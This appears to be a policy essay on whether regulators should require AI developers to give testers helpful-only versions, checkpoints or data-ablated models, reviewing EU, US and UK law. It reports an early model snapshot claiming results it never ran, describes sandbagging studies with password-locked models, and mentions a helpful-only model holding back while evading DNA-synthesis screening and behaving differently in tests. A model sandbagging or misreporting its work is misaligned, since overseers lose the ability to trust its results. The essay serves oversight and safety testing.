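# Should regulators require AI developers to supply special model versions for safety testing?

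## Why safety testers want versions the public never gets

Companies that develop large AI models usually offer customers one version of each model but often hold others, and safety testers can learn things from these that they can't learn from the public version. An evaluation-only variant is a version that a developer keeps or makes for testing and does not offer to the public. One example is the helpful-only version, which follows instructions but lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful ones. Another is an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished. A developer can also make a data-ablated model by leaving chosen data out of training, so that testers can compare it with a model trained on everything.

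Some developers already choose to share some of these versions with outside testers. A regulator could require them to, and could also require developers to keep or make versions they otherwise would not. Whether it should do so depends on what testers can learn from each version, which depends on how developers make a model.

### How a developer makes a model

The weights of a language model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what text it produces in response to its input. A developer sets them by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its Claude models lists material from the public internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models, all of which the company cleaned and filtered. Pretraining yields the base model, which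 can continue a passage of text on almost any subject but does not dependably answer questions, and the developer has not yet trained it to refuse any.

During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or "snapshots", partly so that engineers can resume from the last one if the hardware fails. The checkpoints also record how the model developed.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and rewards it for producing more like them. The model also learns to refuse some requests at this stage. The last layer of protection is a set of classifiers, which are filters outside the model's weights that check what users ask and what the model answers. When a classifier flags a conversation with an Anthropic model, it can end the conversation or hand it to a less capable model.

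Developers produce each variant at a different point in training. To make a data-ablated model, a developer has to remove the data before the model is trained on it, which for most factual knowledge means before or during pretraining, and then repeat the rest of the training. Developers save checkpoints throughout training, and the base model is one of them. They make the helpful-only version in post-training, either by teaching the base model to follow instructions without teaching it to refuse, or by training the refusals out of a model that already refuses.

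### Turning off filters and changing weights

Anthropic offers the same model weights under two names. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has classifiers that block certain requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Loosening a filter requires no new training, and the model keeps everything it learned in post-training, including when to refuse. For example, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models did.

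A tester who wants those refusals gone needs different weights, in the form of a helpful-only version. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list the ability to disable the classifiers around a model separately from access to a version that never had what they call harmlessness training. A tester may well need both, because a filter can block an answer that a helpful-only version would give.

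The usual terms blur this difference. Within a few lines, Anthropic describes both its helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, although in one of its tests it ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except those for cybersecurity. If a regulation asked for "the version without safeguards", a developer could plausibly supply either one, and testers would get quite different results. Comparative wording is safer. For example, the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers lists the version with the fewest safety mitigations among its examples of adequate access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

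### What testers look for in each version

Testers use a helpful-only version to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Users find prompts that get around refusals, and a thief who obtained the weights could train the refusals away and run the model without filters. A tester who examines only the released model cannot tell how much of a reassuring result comes from the model's limited abilities and how much from its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that when testers are limited to the commercial product, its guardrails can hide the upper limit of what the model can do. However, results from a helpful-only version show the worst case rather than what an ordinary customer will get.

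Earlier checkpoints can also help testers find out when and how a behaviour arose. Anthropic reports, for example, that an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and then said one strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had not run anything. A tester could give a similar task to a series of checkpoints and see where invented results first appear. If they are already common in the base model, the habit probably comes from the pretraining data. If they appear halfway through post-training, the developer has a much narrower stretch of training to search for the cause. Checkpoints also show how behaviour changes during training. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement of risk on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

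Timing is limited evidence of what caused a behaviour, because a lot changes between any two checkpoints. The model has seen more data of every kind, and the developer may also have changed the training method. To establish the cause, a tester needs two models that differ in one known respect, and a data-ablated model is meant to provide that comparison. Suppose a model is good at virology. A developer could train a second one in the same way but without specialist virology papers, and test both. If the second model does nearly as well, it learned the subject from other data, and filtering out those papers would offer little protection. Information about the training data is a cheaper substitute. Charnock and colleagues note that it helps evaluators infer which dangerous capabilities a model may have learned, but those inferences still need to be tested. Because training a large model twice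 is expensive, researchers may run the comparison on a smaller or cheaper proxy model, but they then have to argue that the result carries over to the full-size one.

### Reading a low score

A model may get a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge because it doesn't know the answers, because it refused to answer some of the questions, or because it is sandbagging, which *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model concealing its true capabilities. If the model doesn't know the answers, the low score is good news. If it refused, the public is only as safe as the refusal training is robust. If it was sandbagging, the score is worthless, and the model's other results become doubtful too.

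OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests OpenAI gave the model on the practical laboratory knowledge a novice would need to produce a known biological threat. OpenAI reported each score twice, once unadjusted and once with every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as correct, which gives an upper limit. It compared both scores with a reference level based on how human experts had done.

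| Test | Score as it stood | Refusals counted as correct | Expert line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Virology problems, some with images | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

In three of the four tests, the refusals don't affect the conclusion, since both scores fall on the same side of the expert line. The exception is the multiple-choice test, which has 60 questions, so the two percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and six wrong answers. To reach the expert line, the model needed to get ten of those 16 right. Guessing among the four options would have added about four correct answers, for a total of 70%, which is below the line. If the model had answered the 16 as accurately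 as the other 44, of which it got 38 right, it would have scored about 86%, which is above the line. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, in effect makes this assumption on some of its own tests by leaving refused questions out of the count. But a model presumably refuses the more dangerous questions, and there is no strong reason to think that it would answer those exactly as accurately as the others.

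With a helpful-only version, a tester could put the 16 questions to the model and count the answers. This is the simplest argument for the variant, but the table also shows its limits, since a little arithmetic was enough on the other three tests. OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology anyway, as a precaution.

OpenAI did run a helpful-only version on a harder set of tests, which concern the design of new biological threats. On a test of predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version scored 0.35, both well below OpenAI's warning line of 0.60. On another, about how readily bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45 against a line of 0.75. Removing the refusals changed little, so refusals are unlikely to explain the low scores. The natural explanation is that the model lacks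 the ability, although better elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do, for instance with better prompts or tools) might still have raised the scores. Anthropic similarly took several of its biology scores from a helpful-only snapshot because refusals were lowering the results.

Sandbagging is much harder to exclude. Taylor and colleagues had one team train some models to underperform unless a password appeared in the prompt, and mix them with ordinary models. A second team, not told which were which, could not reliably identify the underperformers. Reading transcripts failed when those models had learned to imitate a weaker model. Training them to stop refusing did not restore the hidden ability either, so a helpful-only version can still get a falsely low score. Training each model on a single correct answer to a question from the test did restore it. This sometimes raised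 the scores of ordinary models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for proving it. The experiment may overstate how hard sandbagging is to detect, since a model that came to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch than one trained to do it. It may also understate how hard hidden abilities are to restore, because password-trained models may give them up more easily.

These results should reduce confidence in the checks that developers run now. Anthropic had a grader model read 500 transcripts of a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 taking biology tests, and it found no sign of sandbagging. That is mildly reassuring, but the imitators defeated transcript reading. OpenAI concluded from its own experiments that it would probably not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra. Earlier checkpoints can offer a clue. If one checkpoint does well on a test and a later one does badly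 without refusing anything, the model has either lost the ability or stopped showing it, and the tester knows what to investigate.

### Duties to share, keep and make

A regulator that wants testers to have these versions could impose any of three duties. One, a sharing duty, would require a developer to give testers a version that already exists. The developer has already paid for the training, so its remaining burdens are the work of arranging access and the risk that comes with it. Charnock and colleagues note that safeguards take up staff time and that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack. They think developers can probably manage both problems with methods other industries already use.

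A retention duty would require developers to keep versions they might otherwise delete. Storage costs far less than training, but developers would also have to guard the copies for as long as the duty lasts, because checkpoints of capable models are worth stealing. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. A retention duty also has to be in force before anyone knows which checkpoints will matter, since testers cannot examine deleted ones.

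A creation duty would require a developer to make a version that would not otherwise exist. This takes computing power and staff away from other work and may delay a release. Somebody also has to specify what to make, such as which data to leave out or how thoroughly to remove the refusals, and a poor specification could waste a whole training run. A developer that has never made a helpful-only version has none that could leak or be stolen, and the duty would make it create a dangerous model so that testers could study it.

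The same variant can fall under different duties at different companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already make helpful-only versions, so a sharing duty would cover those, while a developer that makes none would face a creation duty. A retention duty is needed for a checkpoint only if the developer would otherwise delete it. A full-size data-ablated model will nearly always require a creation duty, because a company has little commercial reason to train the same large model twice.

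For each variant, the official therefore has to decide whether to leave the choice to the developer or require the developer to share, keep or make it, and how dangerous a model must be before the requirement applies. The decision depends largely on whether testers could learn the same thing more cheaply, as they could on three of OpenAI's four tests. If they could not, the official has to judge whether the knowledge is worth the expense and the risk of having one more copy of the model to protect.

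## What regulators can already demand

Of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, only the EU has a law that lets a regulator order an AI developer to provide access to a model for testing. The European Commission enforces that law, and could probably use it to obtain a helpful-only version or an earlier checkpoint that the developer already has. It would have a much weaker case for making a developer keep a version or train a new one. The US government's testing framework is formally voluntary, and British testers need developers' consent.

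### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Independent experts drafted the Code's safety chapter for the European Commission, assuming that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

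Companies that sign the Code promise testers access to less restricted model versions both before and after release. For the full risk assessment before release, Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to give its testing teams adequate access to the model. This includes, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". Appendix 3.5 extends this requirement to independent external evaluators, whom the company must normally bring in alongside its own staff. After release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give outside evaluators free access to the least restricted counterpart of its most capable model on the market.

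A company can skip external evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, or if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second exemption also removes the duty to give access after release. To claim it, the company must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous abilities. Refusals can lower these scores, so a company could be exempt from sharing a helpful-only version because of scores that such a version would have corrected. The Code reduces this problem by also requiring companies to make a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities in those tests.

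The words "if it exists" mean that developers must share a helpful-only version they already have but don't have to create one. But the condition applies only to helpful-only versions, which are given as an example. Every developer has some version with fewer mitigations than the rest, even if it is only the base model or the released model with its filters off. A company that never made a helpful-only version therefore can't cite that as a reason to give evaluators only the commercial product.

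Data-ablated models fit this wording badly. The Code counts filtering the training data as a safety mitigation, so if a developer removed dangerous biology papers before training, then on a literal reading the least restricted version would be one trained with those papers included, which will rarely exist. If the developer instead released a model trained on all the data and made a filtered one for comparison, the clause would not cover the filtered model, because it has more mitigations than the released one. Evaluators would have to rely on the information about relevant training data that Appendix 3.4 also covers.

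Appendix 3.2 comes closer to requiring companies to create special versions. Signatories must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and the appendix lists fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, among the methods. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, anyone who downloads them could train the refusals away, so the company's testers would need to do the same, which would produce a helpful-only version. The argument is weaker for a model that stays on the company's servers, because an outsider would have to steal the weights first. The testers might also meet the standard by finding prompts that get past the refusals.

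The Code does little to stop a company from deleting a version. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they have published or "securely deleted" them, so the drafters evidently treated deletion as normal. An evaluator could object to deletion because the Code requires tests to be reproducible, and nobody can repeat a test on a deleted model. But that objection would apply only to the version the evaluator tested, and a company might reply that good records satisfy the requirement.

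### How binding the Code is

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still assess and reduce its models' risks. Article 55(2) of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets developers rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard. This is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither must satisfy the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

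Following the Code counts in a developer's favour, but only a harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity". A developer that follows such a standard can expect the Commission to treat it as complying with the duties the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission may approve a code and give it what the Act's recitals, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces them, call "general validity" across the EU. Approval would strengthen the Code's standing, but developers could still comply in another way.

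A signatory that breaks its promise to share a helpful-only version has therefore not necessarily broken the law, although it would have to explain how it could assess the model's risks properly without testing that version. If a future harmonised standard leaves the promise out, developers could follow the standard and gain the presumption of conformity. For now, most of the relevant developers have signed up to the promise, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

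### The Commission's power to order access

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model whether or not its developer has signed. It may do so to check compliance when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may request access through an API, which lets software send requests to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons for the request and set a deadline. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

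The Act leaves open how far those "further" means go, so the Commission drafted more detailed rules. The draft of 12 March 2026 listed access to the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Uuk (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. Uuk welcomed the list but thought it incomplete, and asked the Commission to make clear that its powers cover both the version with guardrails and versions that show what a model can do before the developer applies safety mitigations. The exact versions would depend on how the developer builds its models, and Uuk suggested that the Commission specify them in technical guidance.

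CCIA Europe, a technology industry trade association, thought the draft already went too far. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) called the access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It asked the Commission to prefer API access and use deeper access only as a last resort, because weights and source code contain valuable trade secrets. It also objected to a power to make developers switch off their logs during an evaluation.

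The European Commission adopted the final text in July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Article 2 still covers weights, infrastructure and employee-level access, and it now makes clear that the Commission can ask for more access than employees have. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and each decision must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. The Commission did not adopt CCIA Europe's preference for APIs or Uuk's request that the text name versions without mitigations.

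A developer could argue that the Commission considered such versions and chose to leave them out, while the Commission could answer that employee-level access already includes them. The omission is weak evidence for either side, and the regulation's wording matters more.

### Share, make or keep

The Commission has a good case that it can order a developer to share a version that already exists. If a developer's safety staff can run a helpful-only version, employee-level access should include it. Article 2 also entitles the Commission to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation. The developer's best reply is that the Act gives access only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which could mean only the model it sells. A helpful-only version has different weights and was never put on the market. But the Code consistently treats it as a version of the same model. The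 developer's reading would also prevent the Commission from investigating what happens when safeguards fail, which is a large part of the systemic risk it has to assess.

The case for making a developer create a version rests on another sentence in Article 2, which requires developers to ensure that access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Refusal training is technical and can impede a test of dangerous knowledge, so on this reading a developer with no helpful-only version would have to make one. But the sentence more naturally refers to obstacles to reaching the model, such as request limits, filters or restrictive contracts, while refusals are part of the model itself. A court would probably prefer this narrower reading, because a duty to give access normally assumes that there is already something to give access to, and an implementing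 regulation can't impose duties that go beyond the law it implements.

The Commission may be able to avoid this dispute for helpful-only versions. If its experts have the weights and the same access as the developer's engineers, they could train the refusals out themselves. The regulation mentions the power to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model, but a developer might argue that this does not cover retraining. Employee-level access is the stronger basis, because some employees retrain models as part of their job. The same approach would not produce a data-ablated model, because Article 2 is hard to read as including a right to take over a developer's data centre and repeat the training.

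Regulators have the weakest case under existing law for making a developer keep old versions. An order under Article 92 covers what the developer has when the order arrives. If the developer deleted a checkpoint six months earlier for ordinary reasons, it can't hand that checkpoint over and has probably broken no rule. But deleting a version after the Commission has asked for it would be a failure to provide access.

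The Commission might also try to order interim measures, which are temporary orders for urgent cases. Article 5(3) of the regulation gives blocking a model from the market as one example, and an order to preserve checkpoints would be much milder. But the Commission would first need preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the Act, and there would have to be an urgent risk of serious damage. CCIA Europe argued in its response that the Act does not allow interim measures against these models. Even if the Act does allow them, they could preserve evidence in a particular case but would not create a general duty to keep checkpoints.

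### Fines and how the Commission uses its powers

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently failing to give access under Article 92. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under a code of practice, so a signatory's promise to share a helpful-only version could affect the amount.

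The developer has a right to respond before the Commission imposes a fine. The March draft allowed at least 14 days for this, CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, and the final regulation gives at least 21 days. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A dispute over whether a helpful-only version counts as part of "the model" could therefore last long after the model's release. Uuk noted in April that the Act mentions periodic penalty payments, which would build up while a developer refuses to comply, but gives no grounds or maximum for them.

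The European Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal orders for when these are not enough. It can also get access by agreement. On 1 June, two months before the powers applied, it confirmed that Anthropic had agreed to give it access to its Mythos model, as reported in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). An official who wants helpful-only versions from a cooperative developer may find it quicker to ask for them explicitly than to test the limits of Article 2.

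### The US framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that told federal agencies to design a voluntary testing framework with AI developers. A participating developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would apparently not qualify.

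The order does not mention helpful-only versions, checkpoints or any other variant, so it imposes none of the three duties. Section 3(c) also prevents agencies from using the section to require a licence or approval before release. The framework might give more detail about versions, but the administration has kept it secret since finalising it in August. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it.

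Some critics think the arrangement is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal-affairs site Lawfare, called it a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner had already made the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, the progressive think tank where Conner works on technology policy. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch. Conner argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did.

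The legal basis for such a system is doubtful. According to Just Security, the order relies on no existing statute, and courts would quickly block any attempt to turn it into a permit system without one. Conner argues, however, that developers may comply whether or not the government would win in court, because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. The record covers only two companies in one month, but the sequence makes it hard to regard OpenAI's cooperation as entirely voluntary.

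The same pressure could get developers to supply special model versions. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that one stated reason for the controls on Anthropic was a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Testing a helpful-only version would have been an obvious way to find out how much a successful jailbreak could expose. An agency could request an existing version during the 30 days or ask a developer to make one, and many developers would probably agree. But since no public rule defines what the government may ask for, a developer can't tell when it has done enough, and a later administration could drop the practice without changing any law.

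### State laws and bills in Congress

California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models (Pillsbury, 2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Under SB 53, a developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A helpful-only version used only for testing would not trigger that duty. Neither law appears to give the state a right to test any version of a model. The reports could still help a regulator elsewhere, because a developer that describes its tests on a helpful-only version reveals that it has one.

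The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would go much further. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025 to set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to provide the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", according to the text on congress.wiki. The materials may include the system's code, its training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, even as an open-source release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

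That wording would support a strong duty to share, although it leaves open the same question of whether a helpful-only version is part of "the system". It does not expressly require developers to make a version. But with the code, weights and training data, the department could in principle make its own, including a data-ablated one if it had enough computing power. The Commission's regulation does not list training data among the things the Commission can demand access to.

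More recent proposals rely on private auditors. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it "sufficient access", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The auditor would check that the developer follows its published safety framework and that the framework is adequate. An auditor could argue that it can't judge adequacy without a helpful-only version, but a developer whose framework never mentions one could simply point that out. The draft would also temporarily override some state AI laws.

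Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill also provides for licensed verification organisations. A new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing and overseeing them, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Those rules could naturally specify which versions an auditor may test. This bill and the Senate bill will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

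### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who drafted the European Commission's safety chapter have noted. The institute can ask a developer for a helpful-only version or a set of checkpoints, but the developer breaks no access rule by refusing, or even by withholding the model entirely. Parliament would have to pass a new law before the institute could impose any of the three duties.

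## Requiring a version without refusal training

The helpful-only version has the strongest case of any special version a regulator could require, because testers can't properly measure some dangerous abilities in a model that refuses to use them. Anthropic and OpenAI already make such versions and let some external evaluators test them, so for these companies a sharing requirement would mostly make an existing practice mandatory. But a helpful-only version can be less capable than the model on sale, in which case a low score could wrongly suggest that the model on sale is safe. A regulator that requires a helpful-only version therefore also needs a way to check that it is as capable as the model on sale.

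### How developers make one

A developer can make a helpful-only version by leaving out refusal training. If the developer repeats all the rest of post-training, the result should be about as capable as the released model, but the developer pays for much of post-training twice. Splitting off the helpful-only version partway through costs less, but that version misses whatever the main model learns later.

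The alternative is to train the refusals out of a model that already has them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. They trained a nearly finished copy further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. With light tuning of the training settings, it also kept its general abilities, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Anthropic also trains safeguards away to make its helpful-only versions.

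The need for tuning suggests that a careless attempt would do some damage. Neither route guarantees a model that never refuses. Pretraining text may include examples of AI assistants declining requests, and some developers add text that other models wrote, so a model could learn to refuse without any refusal training.

### Anthropic's biology tests

Anthropic found that refusals tended to lower Mythos 5.1's results in several kinds of test on biological and chemical weapons. These included red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model; uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a task; and automated tests of skills relevant to known biological weapons. Anthropic took several of the results from a helpful-only snapshot saved before training finished. It used the final model for automated tests on novel weapons, which had not provoked refusals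 in the previous model, Mythos 5.

Even the helpful-only snapshot refused, or did less than its best, on a small share of the harmful tasks. Anthropic had looked into the same problem with Mythos 5 in June. A grader model read 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from a helpful-only version taking the biology tests, and a researcher then read those it flagged. In six of the 1,700, the helpful-only version considered refusing in its written reasoning but then went ahead. In two more, it was designing DNA fragments to evade the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders, and it wrote that it did not intend to push the evasion too far.

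Anthropic thought this rate, eight in 1,700 or about one in 200, was unlikely to have had a significant effect, partly because the model generally did the work anyway. But the average may understate the problem, because both cases of holding back came from a task that closely resembles real misuse, where a regulator most needs the model's full effort. Anthropic also found transcripts in which the model justified helping partly because it was in a test. That could make a result too high, since the same model might help a real attacker less.

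Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 with the finished model, although it expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic regards a score above 0.80 on either task as notable. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped steps the marking scheme rewards. That may be right, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether the helpful-only version was also slightly worse at virology.

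For Mythos 5.1, the same uncertainty affects a more important conclusion. The red-teamers generally worked with the helpful-only snapshot, and the biology experts gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reviewers found over-optimistic plans and guessed figures for yields and doses. Anthropic acknowledges that some of these flaws may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. Yet Anthropic also cites poor calibration as one reason it decided that the model falls short of its higher danger threshold, which concerns novel weapons. If the snapshot exaggerated that flaw, it made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic says it is somewhat uncertain about the decision, and it has kept strict biology safeguards on the public model anyway.

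### Which companies make and share them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) asked developers six questions about external testing before release. The table shows what eight developers had said by the end of 2025, in their answers or in public documents, about their own tests and the access they gave outsiders.

| Developer | Helpful-only version in its own tests | Least restricted version given to outsiders |
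|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, in weapons-related tests | Pre-release snapshots |
| OpenAI | Yes, tests not specified | Helpful-only version or base model |
| Google DeepMind | Not reported | Gemini 2.5 Pro with safety filters off |
| xAI | Not reported | Helpful-only version or base model |
| Z.ai | Not reported | Helpful-only version or base model |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not reported | Not reported |

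The survey counted sharing a helpful-only version and sharing a base model as the same answer, so xAI and Z.ai may have shared only a base model. A base model would be a poor replacement because it can fail a long task simply by not following the instructions, even if it knows the biology. xAI also didn't name its evaluators, so its answer is hard to check. Any legal requirement should specify the helpful-only version.

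Google's evaluators had less access than OpenAI's, because Gemini 2.5 Pro could still refuse with its filters off. Google's own tests used other ways of drawing out the model's abilities, including repeated attempts, tools and carefully designed prompts. These methods can raise scores a good deal, but they don't reliably get a model to answer when it refuses.

Anthropic's position is clearer now than in 2025. In September 2026, it reported that it has external evaluators test versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. This testing is part of the framework Anthropic uses to comply with the EU's Code of Practice and California's law. That suggests regulation has already had some influence, although Anthropic might have shared these versions anyway. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only checkpoint of Astra before release, along with an ordinary pre-release checkpoint and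 two configurations with safeguards.

Less information is available about the other companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai as respondents to the survey for its July edition, but not xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or the French developer Mistral. The xAI answer in the table therefore dates from 2025 and describes access to Grok-4. A regulator would learn most from imposing a duty to share on the companies that disclose least about testing, even if it found that they had nothing to share.

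### How much difference the refusals make

Few developers publish scores for both the standard and helpful-only versions of a model on the same test. OpenAI did so for Astra on four tests of biological design. On two of them, the protein and bat coronavirus tests, the differences were small and went in opposite directions. In the third, the model predicts which mutations will appear as a virus and the bacteria it infects evolve together, and lower scores are better. The standard version scored 13.13 and the helpful-only version scored 12.58, against a warning line of 9.40. Removing the refusals closed about 15% of the distance to that line. On the fourth test, on whether proteins bind to each other, both versions scored zero.

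These tests are stand-ins for dangerous work. One uses a human protein, another uses viruses that infect only bacteria, and the coronavirus test uses results from experiments with viruses that could not reproduce. A model has less reason to refuse these than a request for help with a weapon. The gap in scores is much wider when the request is openly dangerous. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a test that requires long written answers about biological threats, and the model they planned to release scored 0.0 because it refused. After they trained away its refusals and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than human experts. Some of that increase came from the biology training, so the increase overstates the effect of the refusals alone. On their other three biology tests, the original model seldom refused.

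OpenAI found a similarly wide gap in cybersecurity between its standard configuration and Daybreak Blue, a looser one it offers to vetted defenders. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would write working demonstrations of software flaws, the standard configuration completed 2.4% of the tasks and Daybreak Blue completed 92%. But Daybreak Blue is not a helpful-only version. OpenAI designed it to keep refusing work outside its defensive purpose, and on a separate test covering a wider range of cyber requests, it fully completed only 3.5%. Evaluators therefore can't use it to learn what the model would do with no refusals at all.

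The value of a helpful-only version depends heavily on the test. When a test consists of separate questions, the tester can often do without one by counting every refusal as a correct answer, as OpenAI did. This method doesn't work well for long tasks. If a model works for three hours and then declines one step, counting the whole task as a success makes almost any model look dangerous, while counting it as a failure hides what the model could have done next. Red teaming has no list of questions to re-mark, and the experts need a model that will work with them, which is why Anthropic's testers used the helpful-only snapshot.

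Helpful-only versions also make it easier to compare one generation of models with the next. OpenAI noticed that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some biology tests, so a comparison of the released versions could show a drop in ability when only the willingness to answer had changed. SecureBio avoided this problem by comparing the helpful-only versions of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of getting past DNA screening. Astra scored 0.728 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.726, so the newer model was hardly any more dangerous on that test.

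### What a helpful-only version can't show

Testing a helpful-only version doesn't measure how likely the refusals are to fail in practice, so testers also need the released model. SecureBio also tested a configuration of Astra with its safeguards on, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. A good result on that test can justify releasing a model whose helpful-only version is alarming. Even a moderately capable model can be a serious concern if it does badly.

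A version without refusal training is also weak evidence of how the released model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, for example whether it lies to users or takes actions they didn't ask for. Nobody knows in advance what else removing the refusals will change. Anthropic checked this for Mythos 5 by having another model run about 1,450 investigations of each version. It found few significant differences, and the helpful-only version rarely took harmful actions on its own initiative. The largest changes were that its actions matched its stated views less well, since it often wrote that it shouldn't help with something and then helped, and that its apparent wellbeing differed.

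That result somewhat eases the worry that a helpful-only version might sabotage its own tests, but it doesn't allow a regulator to test one version and draw conclusions about the other. Anthropic described the check as lightweight, ran it on only one model, and left out the measures of cooperation with misuse because it expected them to get worse. Tests of honesty and unauthorised actions should use the released model, and a developer required to supply a helpful-only version should not be allowed to withhold the released one.

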